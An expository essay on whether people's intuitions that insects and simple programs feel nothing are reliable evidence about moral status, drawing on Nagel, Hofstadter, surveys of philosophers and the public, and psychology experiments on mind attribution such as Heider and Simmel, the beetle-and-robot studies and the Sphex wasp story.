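# Are intuitions that insects and simple programs have no experience reliable guides to moral status?

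## What the intuition says and how widely it is shared

People readily believe that a bat has experiences, that being a bat feels like something. Many find it just as obvious that being a mosquito or a character in a computer game feels like nothing. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an enemy in a shooting game that makes and carries out plans, ducks when the player fires, and cries out when hit. Players who hear the cry do not normally think the character is in pain.

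People draw moral conclusions from these judgements. If a mosquito feels nothing, it seems to follow that swatting it does not wrong it. How far we can trust that conclusion depends on how often such judgements are right and on whether a being must have experiences to count morally.

The *intuition* at issue is the immediate judgement, reached without argument, that insects and simple programs have no experience. A creature or system has *experience* (philosophers often write "phenomenal consciousness") when there is something it is like for it to be in some state. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A *mental state* is any state of a mind, including beliefs, desires and perceptions that may go unfelt. *Nociception* is the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli, which can occur without felt pain. A being has *moral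 status* when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it consideration. *Mind attribution* is judging that something has mental states, whether or not it has them.

### Nagel's bat and Hofstadter's mosquito

The definition of experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which argues that physical accounts of the mind leave out its subjective side. Nagel needed an animal that readers would agree has experience, but whose experience they could not imagine. Bats are mammals, and he thought they were as sure to have experience as mice, pigeons or whales. But they navigate by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. He chose bats over wasps or flounders because, further down the evolutionary tree, people "gradually shed their faith that there is experience there at all".

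Nagel is reporting a fact about his readers here. He does not argue that wasps lack experience, or say that he himself has stopped believing they have it. Two pages earlier, he writes only that we cannot be sure that simpler organisms have experience, and that it is very difficult to say in general what would be evidence of it.

Another passage in Nagel's essay counts against treating the loss of faith as knowledge. Nagel imagines Martians who cannot conceive what it is like to be human because their minds have the wrong structure. They might conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, and we know they would be wrong. Nagel is answering people who doubt that bat experience has a definite character, and he assumes that bats have experience. But the same caution applies to wasps. Someone who tries and fails to imagine a wasp's experience may have found that there is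 none, or may only have reached the limits of human imagination.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further and argued for the intuition in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). His argument relies on what he calls symbols, which are structures in a brain that each correspond to a category, such as dog or chair, and become active when the animal perceives or thinks of an instance. On his account, an animal perceives when many incoming signals activate a few symbols out of a large store, whereas a camera only receives signals. The animal begins to have a self when it applies some of those categories to itself.

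Hofstadter then suggests that a mosquito might have three categories, for things to feed on, places to land and things to flee. But he thinks simpler machinery could do the same work without categories, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. A mosquito with more symbols would have to carry more neurons, and would lose out to lighter and faster rivals. He doubts that mosquitoes feel hot, hungry or frightened, or that they feel pain. He compares their flight from a hand to the knee-jerk reflex, and asks whether a mosquito has more of an inner life than a knee. He also thinks that a self-driving desert vehicle perceives its surroundings at least as well as a mosquito does.

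*A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a review in Scientific American, describes Hofstadter's scale for measuring souls in "hunekers", on which an average human has 100. He gives the mosquito one ten-billionth of a huneker, or about a trillionth of a human soul. Hofstadter admits that the figure is flippant and calls the judgement behind it a subjective guess.

Hofstadter makes two main assumptions in the passage, though a hostile reviewer counted "roughly ten thousand blind assumptions" (*A Tiny and Swattable Mind*, Open Letters Monthly). The first is that a mosquito's behaviour needs no categories, which is a question for entomologists. The second is that a creature without symbols cannot feel. Someone who thinks an animal could feel pain without a concept of pain, or of itself, has no reason to accept the comparison with the knee.

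Hofstadter expects some readers to reply that nobody can know what goes on in a mosquito. He bets ten dollars that these readers would swat one without a second thought, and says that people's actions show their opinions better than their words do. He would probably win the bet with most readers, but that would not prove much. A person who is unsure whether mosquitoes feel anything may swat one because it bites, or out of habit. Even if swatting did reveal a firm belief that mosquitoes feel nothing, the belief could still be false.

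### Three separate claims

In the mosquito passage, Hofstadter runs together three claims, though one could accept some of them and reject others. He denies that the mosquito has mental states such as knowledge or belief, and he denies that it has experience. In the bet about swatting, he also assumes that a creature with almost no inner life has almost no moral claim on anyone.

Experiences are mental states, so a thing with no mental states has no experience. But a thing with no experience may still have other mental states. Nagel thought that one could ascribe functional states, which are identified by what they do, to automata that behaved like people but experienced nothing. Even the enemy in the shooting game has goals and acts on plans, and a philosopher with an undemanding notion of desire could say that it wants to hit the player without supposing that it feels this desire.

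A lack of experience does not settle moral status either. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) observe in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that many ethical frameworks make experience a necessary condition for moral status. Muehlhauser leans the same way. If a fish is not conscious, he is not sure he cares whether it gets what it prefers, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists several philosophers who ground moral standing in kinds of desire or agency that don't require consciousness. If they are right, some existing AI systems may have moral standing. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it is far from settled whether consciousness is necessary for moral status, or whether it is sufficient.

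### What reliability requires

The intuition is a reliable guide to moral status only if people deny experience more often where it is absent than where it is present, and only if experience bears on moral status. If experience had no bearing on moral status, we could learn nothing about what we owe insects from a correct judgement about whether they have it.

People can mistakenly deny experience to something that has it (a *false negative*) or attribute experience to something that lacks it (a *false positive*). Wherever the intuition that insects and simple programs have no experience is wrong, the mistake is a false negative.

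The first condition can be stated more exactly with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the evidence is that an animal strikes people as having no experience, and the hypothesis is that it has none. Suppose, for illustration, that people would deny experience to nine in ten of the small animals that lack it and to nine in ten of those that have it. The ratio would be 1, and a denial would not be evidence either way, however confident people were. If they denied experience to only three in ten of the small animals that have it, the ratio would be 3, and a denial would triple the odds that the animal has no experience.

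The ratio for the disputed cases is the one that matters. Someone could tell cats from stones perfectly using a crude rule about fur and still have no skill at judging whether ants have experience.

Nobody can measure this ratio directly. Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025), in *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, point out that there is no unambiguous benchmark for people's beliefs about animal minds, so they designed a study that compares laypeople with experts. Agreement among people is a poor substitute for accuracy, but it is still worth checking, because an appeal to what is obvious is much weaker if half of the people asked do not find it obvious.

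### How far people agree

The fullest figures for philosophers come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which about 1,090 respondents answered a question about which groups have "some members" that are conscious.

| Group | Accept or lean towards "some are conscious" | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% |
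| AI systems at the time | 3.4% | 82.4% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% |

Belief that animals have experience declines from cats to worms much as Nagel described, although most philosophers now think that fish like his flounder have it. They split almost evenly on flies, with more than a quarter taking neither side. These results may not be representative, because only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey, and many of those who answered this question had volunteered for extra ones.

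Animal-behaviour researchers are, if anything, slightly more willing to attribute minds to insects. *Animal emotions and consciousness* (Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 100 of them and found that 51% thought at least some insects are conscious. 67% thought at least some have emotions, though only a quarter ascribed emotions to most or all insects. The sample was small and self-selected. Zipple and colleagues also defined consciousness for respondents as an animal's awareness of its own existence. This is a stricter test than experience, since a fly might feel pain without being aware that it exists, so the 51% may well understate how many would grant insects experience.

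Zipple and colleagues conclude that the researchers they surveyed tend to assume an animal lacks consciousness when they are unsure. Respondents rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.5 for non-human primates to 2.5 for insects. Across the eight groups of animals, the higher the average confidence, the more widely respondents ascribed consciousness (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). Very few felt confident that any group lacked it. One respondent, who denied consciousness to every non-human animal, commented, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." A denial of that kind follows from a rule about the burden of proof, so it is not further evidence that insects feel nothing.

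Of the same researchers, 81% said that evolutionary closeness to humans is not at all necessary for emotions, but 68% said that it had played at least some part in their answers.

Other groups show a similar division, with some exceptions. In *Exploring Compassion towards Laboratory Animals*, a survey of biomedical students in the UK and China, 32% were certain or fairly sure that fruit flies are conscious, against 61% for rats and 73% for other humans. Only 86% were that sure of their own consciousness, which suggests that some did not understand the word as philosophers do. The conservationists in *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* rated the honeybee above the tree frog and the salmon, so belief in an animal's consciousness does not simply fall with its distance from humans. Specialists on insect minds do not claim certainty (Chittka,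 Skeels and colleagues, 2025, *The exploration of consciousness in insects*).

In polls, the American public seems to side against the intuition. Perl, Kissinger and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying trends in reporting on the ethical treatment of insects in research*, cite two earlier polls of US adults. In one, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities dates to 2021, 65% of respondents thought that honey bees can feel pain, 56% thought that ants can and 52% thought that termites can. Most of the others were unsure, and only about 8% denied that bees can feel pain and 13% that termites can. In the other poll, 47.2% believed that insects farmed as livestock feed can feel pain and 18.9% were uncertain, so roughly a third said no.

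These answers do not measure the intuition directly. A person can tick "yes" after a moment's thought and still have the immediate sense that a mosquito feels nothing. Some respondents may also have taken "pain" to mean nociception. But attitudes to experiments on insects are consistent with the polls. *Humane refinements improve public willingness to fund future research in entomology* reports a survey of 665 American and 696 British adults. Respondents disliked experiments that kill insects, and disliked them more when the insects suffered damage or noxious stimulation before they died. They were also more willing to fund the research if the scientists made it gentler. People who were sure that insects feel nothing would have little reason to care how the insects were treated.

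There is far less disagreement about machines. A large majority of the philosophers denied that the AI systems of 2020 were conscious. But more of them accepted consciousness in some future AI system than in flies, so their objection was not to machines as such. A third of those who answered a separate question favoured *functionalism* about consciousness, the view that a state is mental because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of.

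Dreksler and colleagues found the same pattern in May 2024, when they surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults, using a definition of experience close to Nagel's. The median estimate of the probability that AI systems had experience at that time was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were higher, about 12% and 16%, so a minority in each group must have given much larger figures. For the year 2100, the medians rose to 70% and 60%. Neither survey included a question about a character in a computer game, but respondents who gave such low figures for current AI systems in general would presumably give even lower ones for a program that follows a short script.

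Jains hold to *ahimsa*, non-violence towards all living beings, and so oppose the usual treatment of insects. Some Buddhists also try to minimise harm to creatures whose capacity for suffering is uncertain. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a review of how insect farmers kill their stock, cites both as examples of moral concern that does not depend on sentience. On that reading, a Jain need not settle whether insects have experience before rejecting the conclusion that they lack moral status. *Ahimsa* does not cover simple programs, such as the enemy in a shooting game, because they are not alive.

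## The cues that make people attribute feeling

The people surveyed about flies, bees and AI systems had time to think, but a creature's looks and movements can incline people towards an answer before they have thought about it. Psychologists have studied these first reactions since the 1940s, and much of what they have found counts against the idea that people initially see insects as having no feelings.

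### Moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed three groups of undergraduate women a stop-motion film lasting about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moved around and inside a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. The shapes had no faces or limbs.

The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a woman. She hides in a room, the stronger man follows her in, and she escapes with his rival.

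Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, then questioned them. Their answers largely agreed. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, angry or something similar. Thirty-three thought the disc entered the house out of fear or to get away from the fight, and 34 thought the large triangle broke the house because it was furious that the others had escaped. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, so the order and timing of the movements must have influenced which emotions people saw.

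Heider and Simmel did not ask whether viewers believed that the disc was afraid, and presumably no viewer believed it. Words for feelings and intentions are convenient, and Heider and Simmel used a few themselves to describe the plot because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. A viewer who called the triangle angry may have meant only that it moved as an angry person would. The experiment shows how little it takes to make people describe something in terms of feelings, but it does not show whether the same cues affect what people believe.

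### The AGENCY model

In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) proposed an "AGENCY model", in which people are automatically disposed to attribute conscious states to anything that has a few simple features. These features are eyes, distinctive kinds of motion, and interactive behaviour, such as turning when someone approaches. People can still resist the disposition. Someone may be inclined to think that a wasp is angry but reject the thought because of something else they believe.

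A creature can have all of these features without being clever or looking much like a human. An ant has eyes, moves by itself and reacts to touch. If the model is right, we should expect people to be somewhat inclined to say that an ant can feel pain, and that the enemy in the shooting game can too.

To test the model, Arico and colleagues asked participants to judge as quickly as possible whether various things, including insects, plants, vehicles and natural objects that move, had mental properties such as feeling pain, happiness and anger. The time pressure was meant to expose conflict between people's inclinations and their beliefs. If an insect's features incline people to say that it feels pain, then anyone who believes that insects feel nothing must overcome that inclination before answering no, which takes time. They should answer no faster for a vehicle, because they have no such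 inclination to overcome.

Participants attributed conscious states to insects more often than to plants, vehicles or moving natural objects. Those who denied that insects had such states responded slowly, as the model predicts.

However, participants were also slow to deny conscious states to plants. The model has trouble explaining this, because plants have no eyes, seldom move visibly by themselves and don't noticeably interact with people. If a slow denial means that someone had to overcome an inclination to attribute conscious states, something other than the three cues must have produced that inclination for plants. The obvious candidate is that plants are alive. Insects are alive too, so their eyes and movements may have affected the result less than the model implies.

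People may also be slow to deny feeling for simpler reasons. They may take longer to reject "a tree feels pain" than "a truck feels pain" because a tree can be injured and die, which makes the first statement less absurd. They may hesitate over insects only because they are unsure, as the philosophers who split almost evenly on flies seem to have been. A slow denial would then show that the question was hard, but not that people were inclined to say yes.

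Comparing how quickly people answer could separate these explanations. If eyes and movement make people more likely to say that an insect feels pain, those who say so should answer faster than those who deny it. If insects are merely hard cases, both groups should answer slowly.

People answering in a hurry attributed feelings to insects, and more readily than to the other things on the list. These answers are better evidence than the reaction times, because interpreting them doesn't require a theory about what a delay means.

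A participant who quickly agrees that ants feel pain may mean that there is something it is like for the ant, or only that ants react to injury. Phelan and Waytz (2012), in *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection*, separate several senses of "conscious". In one of them, a sedated lobster regains consciousness when it begins to respond again, even if it has never felt anything. Phelan and Waytz also describe a dispute over whether ordinary people have the philosopher's concept of experience. Some researchers think people distinguish felt states from states such as belief in roughly the way philosophers do, while others think people don't recognise felt states as a separate class.

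### The beetle and the robot

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, addressed the problem of meaning by asking about many capacities at once and checking which answers went together. Across four studies, about 1,400 US adults rated how capable something was of 40 things, such as getting hungry, feeling guilty or remembering, on a scale from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first two studies, each participant saw a photograph of either a beetle or a robot, and in the third, each participant saw both. Weisman and colleagues chose this pair because they expected people to disagree about them. Almost everyone would credit an adult human with all 40 capacities, so those ratings would not show which capacities people connect. The fourth study covered 21 beings and objects, from a stapler to an adult human.

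Participants did not have to hurry, but most did not deliberate for long. Half of those in the first study finished in 2.67 minutes or less, or at most about four seconds per question.

Weisman and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. In each of the four studies they found the same three groups, which they named after the body, the heart and the mind:

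| Group | Examples of capacities |
|---|---|
| Body | Hunger, pain, tiredness, fear, pleasure |
| Heart | Embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong |
| Mind | Remembering, seeing, detecting sounds, making choices |

"Being conscious" was one of the 40 capacities, and it was grouped mainly with the body. In a factor analysis, a capacity's "loading" shows how closely it follows a group, where 0 means no relation and values near 1 mean a very close one. In the first study, being conscious had a loading of 0.71 on the body group and 0.12 on the mind group. This gap is partly due to the design, because the analysis pooled answers about a beetle and a robot, and any capacity that people grant to beetles and deny to robots will tend to be grouped with hunger. But being conscious still went mainly with the body in the fourth study, which used all 21 things, although the difference was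 smaller (0.65 against 0.38).

The participants did not seem to treat thinking as a condition for feeling. They could see a beetle as hungry, in pain and conscious without crediting it with much memory. Hofstadter reasoned in nearly the opposite way, inferring that the mosquito lacks feeling because it lacks categories.

An influential 2007 study divided mental capacities into experience (such as hunger, fear and joy) and agency (such as planning and self-control), and people rated a robot very low on experience. Weisman and colleagues found the same division when they used the original method, in which people compare many beings on a single capacity. But with their own method, people quite readily agreed that a robot could see things and sense temperatures. Someone who says that a robot sees may mean only that it detects objects, so these answers don't necessarily attribute feeling to it.

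In *The Development of Conceptual Representations of Mental Life*, Weisman (2019) measured how the two profiles differ by asking adults and children aged four to five about both a beetle and a robot, and scoring each group of capacities from 0 to 1. The body questions in this version covered hunger, thirst, tiredness, sickness and smell. The table shows the average gaps between the scores, calculated from her regression estimates.

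| Gap between scores | Beetle, adults | Robot, adults | Beetle, children | Robot, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body minus mind | +0.17 | −0.57 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
| Body minus heart | +0.54 | 0.00 | +0.27 | −0.07 |
| Mind minus heart | +0.38 | +0.58 | +0.09 | +0.13 |

Adults rated the beetle higher on bodily states than on thinking, and the robot far higher on thinking than on bodily states. Scores could only range from 0 to 1, so the size of these gaps means that the average score for bodily states was at least about 0.54 for the beetle and at most about 0.43 for the robot. Adults therefore leaned towards granting the beetle states such as hunger and thirst, although some may have meant only that a beetle needs food and water.

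Young children already distinguished the beetle from the robot in the same way. The beetle's bodily score exceeded its mind score by as much among children as among adults, but the robot's gap was three times as large among adults. This difference alone doesn't establish whether adults deny robots more bodily states than children do or credit robots with more thinking.

These results also count against a simple version of the AGENCY model. The photographs did not show the beetle or the robot moving, and the robot in the first three studies was a small humanoid with a face. If eyes were enough, people should have attributed pain and hunger to the robot about as readily as to the beetle. Their answers must have depended partly on what they already knew about beetles and robots, or at least on whether they took the thing to be alive. Arico and colleagues could reply that the robot did trigger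 an inclination to attribute feeling, which participants then overcame, but the ratings do not show whether this happened.

One surprising 2017 result fits the model better. People's attributions of free will and intentions went together more with their attributions of hunger and pain than with those of reasoning. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people connect free will and intentions with starting to move by oneself, which they also see as a sign of life. Self-starting movement may therefore lead people to attribute feeling by making them think the thing is alive, which would help explain why they were slow to deny that plants feel.

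All of these participants were American. A follow-up put similar questions to 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. The researchers asked about things such as a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost, UMass Amherst reported in 2021. In all five countries, adults and children separated thinking and remembering from bodily sensations such as hunger and pain. People in some countries grouped emotions such as love and guilt with the body, in others with the mind, and in others as a separate category. People across cultures seem to commonly treat feeling pain and being able to think as separate matters. They could still disagree about whether beetles feel pain, because grouping capacities in the same way doesn't mean agreeing on which creatures have them.

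### Moving at a human pace

Heider and Simmel's shapes moved at about the speed of people. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, tested whether speed alone affects how much people attribute a mind to something. They first asked 240 people how fast various things move and how much each appears to have a mind. Participants answered by marking a 115-millimetre line. The average ratings for having a mind were 108 for humans, 32 for the Venus flytrap, 11 for the sunflower and 6 for the rock.

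The closer something's speed was to human speed, the more of a mind people thought it had. They rated very slow and very fast animals lower than those that moved at middling speeds, and brain weight did not predict the ratings. But most of the animals were mammals, and the housefly was the only insect. Animals that move at roughly human speed may resemble humans in other ways that matter more to people.

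Morewedge and colleagues therefore showed 63 students films of the same robots, animations and toy figures at three speeds. The students attributed the most mind to each one when it moved at a human pace. Another 49 students rated real pedestrians as having more of a mind, and as more intelligent and competent, when the pedestrians walked at an ordinary 1.35 metres per second than when they walked at half that speed or 50% faster.

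In the last experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob that oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved the same way in every version, but the people in the background moved faster, slower or at the same speed as the blob. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when it moved at the same speed as the people in the background. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation in ratings, and its statistical significance was borderline. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on the result.

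If the blob finding holds up, it is a clear case of a cue that carries no information about experience. The blob itself did not change between versions, so the extra mind that people saw in it cannot have reflected anything in the blob. The same would apply to a fly that seems mindless because it darts about too fast to follow. If people judged flies by speed alone, they would be equally likely to deny that flies have experience whether or not flies have it, so the likelihood ratio of their denials would be 1.

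However, these experiments measured something broader than feeling. Ratings of the robots and the blob combined consciousness with intention, thought and intelligence, and ratings of the pedestrians included competence. Someone might therefore rate a very fast robot lower because they think it plans less, without having a view about whether it feels less.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the bias may have evolved because it was useful. Guessing what another creature wants helps people predict what it will do, and this is most useful when they can catch it, avoid it or copy it. A fixed rule such as running away works better with something much faster, and something much slower is easy to outmanoeuvre without knowing what it wants. This explanation is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, people's readiness to see minds developed to help them predict behaviour, and it could do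 that well without being accurate about experience.

### From the first response to the denial

Arico and colleagues' results suggest that the intuition that insects feel nothing may often be people's second response, even though it seems immediate to them. A beetle has the features that incline people to attribute feeling, and many do attribute it when they answer quickly. Those who deny it may first have to overcome this inclination, which they could do in a fraction of a second without noticing. A judgement that feels immediate can still depend on beliefs the person picked up from a biology lesson or from other people.

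The evidence for this order of events is not conclusive, because of the plants and because hesitation can have other causes. There is stronger evidence that people often lean towards attributing feeling. People quickly accepted attributions of feeling to insects, adults attributed bodily states to the beetle, and most Americans said in polls that bees and ants can feel pain. Someone who claims that insects obviously feel nothing cannot assume that people in general share that impression.

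It does not follow that insects feel something. Movement alone led nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers to describe pieces of cardboard as frightened or angry. People would likely respond to ants in the same way whether or not ants feel anything, so the response is poor evidence that they do. If the AGENCY model is right, the enemy in the shooting game should trigger this response too, yet players feel no pity for him, which suggests that people can easily set it aside.

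People who deny that insects feel anything must have some further reason or cause for doing so. They may know something about how insects work. Adleberg argues in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that people are unlikely to see a system as an agent when they understand it as a mechanism. They may also feel disgust, or be reacting to how distant insects are from humans. Denying that a beetle feels deserves more weight than the inclination to attribute feeling that it replaced if the denial is based on a fact about the beetle's nervous system that bears on feeling, but not if it is caused by disgust.

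## How knowing the mechanism changes the judgement

People inclined to see feeling in an insect may stop doing so once they learn how it works. *Model of Dual Anthropomorphism* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar sequence for robots, in which a fast process classes an object as humanlike and slower reflection may then moderate the judgement. Insects tend to trigger a fast response of this kind. In Arico and colleagues' timed test, participants attributed pain, happiness or anger to them in 70% of trials. If some people reject this first response because they know the mechanism, their denial is only as well supported as the inference from "I can see how it works" to "it feels nothing".

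### A machine that always does the same thing

In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) tested whether describing something's inner workings changes how much consciousness people attribute to it. Participants recruited online read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human and lives among humans without trouble. In one version, the mechanisms behind its behaviour are deterministic, so the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour. In another, they are indeterministic, so the same inputs could produce different behaviour.

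Participants then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether the humanoid probably has a conscious mental life. In the first study, the statement mentioned consciously seeing colours, experiencing emotions such as joy or fear, and making decisions. Björnsson and Shepherd worried that participants might be reacting only to the part about decisions, so they dropped that part in the second study, but the gap remained.

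Other participants in the first and third studies read that scientists know all the machine's mechanisms in detail. In the "controllable" version, they can therefore predict and steer its behaviour, but in the "uncontrollable" version they still cannot.

| Average rating for conscious mental life | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.54 | 2.71 | 3.08 |
| Indeterministic | 4.17 | 3.98 | 3.71 |
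| Controllable | 3.22 | not tested | 3.56 |
| Uncontrollable | 3.72 | not tested | 3.38 |

A rating of 4 is neutral. Determinism led people to doubt that the machine was conscious, but indeterminism did not persuade them that it was. The size of the effect is uncertain. It accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings in the first study but under 3% in the third, the largest of the three, where it only just reached statistical significance.

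Controllability made no significant difference in either study. The scientists knew the mechanisms in both versions, so this result does not rule out an effect of knowing the mechanism. Predictability may also matter more when people deal with a system than when they read about one. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites recent work listing unexpectedness as one of eight features of a chatbot's behaviour that can lead people to see it as conscious.

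Björnsson and Shepherd suspected that determinism works indirectly, by making the machine seem less of an agent, so in the third study they also asked whether the humanoids had free will, made choices, knew right from wrong and were morally responsible, among other things. They then compared statistical models that made different assumptions about which answers influenced which, using a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. The best model in which at least one of these other judgements influenced the consciousness ratings scored about 3.6 points better than the best model in which none did, which is the weakest grade of evidence under the convention they followed.

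The analysis could not identify which judgement caused the effect. Dropping any single candidate changed the score by at most 1.5 points. Ratings for moral knowledge and for consciousness were closely connected, but either could have influenced the other. The comparison also depends on the models including every important cause. Björnsson and Shepherd add that participants may have found the questions hard to tell apart and answered all of them from one general impression of agency.

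If the indirect account is right, people doubted that the machine was conscious because they doubted that it was free. It is hard to see why a lack of freedom should bear on whether something can feel. If physicists showed that human brains are deterministic, nobody would conclude that they had never been in pain. But the description may also have suggested that the machine could not learn, because it did exactly the same thing "again and again". Björnsson and Shepherd allow that participants may have pictured the deterministic humanoid as simplistic. The best-known story about the mindlessness of insects depends on the same picture.

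### The wasp that repeats herself

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket to feed her young. She leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes in alone, then comes out and drags it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. According to the engineer Dean Wooldridge in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), an experimenter once did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

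Hofstadter called this one of his favourite passages. He coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, which he considered "totally opposite to what we feel we are all about". The philosopher Daniel Dennett retold or alluded to the story in his books for thirty years.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp, but he then tested another colony of the same species. There, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours eventually did the same. At a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that stopped repeating it were exceptions. He gave no reason, though the conclusion suited his belief that insects act from fixed instinct.

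Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular biology book of 1931. According to the same paragraph, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test and got a different result. Their wasp abandoned the routine after a handful of moves on two days and after seven on another. Wooldridge left this out. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

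Later tests were just as mixed. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from one species of digger wasp, while Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from a related one. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time. Ten stopped repeating the visit and took the prey in, five gave up searching for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

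The story therefore has some basis, since more than a third of Brockmann's wasps behaved as it predicts for as long as she kept going. But the evidence does not support the claim that all such wasps are stuck in a loop, let alone all insects. The repetition may not be stupid, either. Teschner found that some wasps use the trip inside to turn around, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn another way of getting into position. Brockmann thought the routine helps because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

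Biology teachers still use Fabre's test. NC State University's *Case Study* presents it as a clear illustration of innate behaviour, and then mentions that wasps of a related species vary.

Keijzer's untested hypothesis is that people keep repeating the wasp story because it abruptly changes how they see the wasp. She seems to be an agent until the experimenter takes control of her, and then a mechanism. He cites a 2003 experiment in which moving shapes stopped looking alive to viewers who could start the display themselves. Björnsson and Shepherd's study gives this idea little support, because describing their humanoid as controllable had no clear effect. But their participants only read about other people having control, which may feel different from having it themselves.

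Even if every *Sphex* wasp repeated this routine indefinitely, we would learn only that the wasps cannot adjust this one routine. A person with severe amnesia may ask the same question forty times in an afternoon, and we do not doubt that they feel anxious each time. The repetition would be evidence against feeling only if feeling required the flexibility that the wasps lack, as it might on Hofstadter's theory of categories.

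### Seeing parts instead of a mind

Adleberg extends her point about mechanisms and agents to consciousness, arguing that readers are unlikely to think a system is conscious when a philosopher explains its behaviour by the causal roles of its parts. One of her examples is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good replies to Chinese messages by following a long list of instructions. Searle thought it absurd to say that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Adleberg suspects that readers would find it easier to accept that the room understands Chinese if he had described only its conversations and left out the person and the instructions.

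Adleberg cites a 2007 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, in which people attributed less free will and moral responsibility to characters when the story explained their behaviour in terms of neuroscience instead of thoughts and plans. She also cites a brain-imaging study by Anthony Jack and colleagues, which gave some people stories and videos that required reasoning about what others were thinking, and gave other people physics puzzles. Social reasoning raised activity in one network of brain regions and lowered it in another, and physical reasoning did the reverse. Adleberg compares the two ways of thinking to a microphone and an infrared detector that share a power supply. While the microphone is on, the detector can't pick up infrared light even if there is some in the room.

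Neither study measured whether people attribute experience, so the evidence for her claim is indirect. Björnsson and Shepherd's results don't provide direct evidence either, because their two machines actually work differently. Isolating the effect of the description would require describing the same system in two ways. Adleberg proposed an experiment close to this but did not run it. Everyone would read the same account of the Chinese room, but some would see pictures of the person inside consulting the instructions, and others would see the room from outside as it communicates with Chinese speakers.

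The brain scans also concern what people can do at the same moment. Someone tracing the nerves in a wasp's leg may not be thinking about whether the wasp is in pain, but they can ask that afterwards. Animal-behaviour researchers presumably know more than most people about how insects work, and about half of those Zipple and colleagues surveyed still thought that at least some insects are conscious. Descriptions can also lead people to see more of a mind in something. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites research in which simply describing an AI system as autonomous or sentient had this effect.

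People can deny that a thing feels anything without knowing how it works. It may be enough to believe that it is the kind of thing that runs by mechanism. Adleberg imagines meeting R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, in a coffee shop. She would be inclined to treat it as an agent, but would recognise it as a robot and conclude that it feels nothing, even though she knows nothing about how it works. A barista who had never heard of robots would probably think it was conscious.

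Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) asked people without philosophical training about Jimmy, a robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms that follows an instruction to move a box of a certain colour. Most agreed that Jimmy saw red but denied that he felt pain. In *You, Robot*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014) suggested that the first answer was misleading because participants wanted to say that Jimmy had registered the colour, and could only do so by agreeing that he "saw" red.

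Fiala and colleagues let participants choose as many statements as they liked from a list that included "Jimmy detected green", "Jimmy saw green" and "Jimmy located the green box". Of those who read about Jimmy, a robot, 28% (7 of 25) chose "saw green", compared with 57% (16 of 28) of those who read about Timmy, a human student who did the same task. The researchers concluded that people who have time to think are guided by the belief, common in our culture, that robots have no minds.

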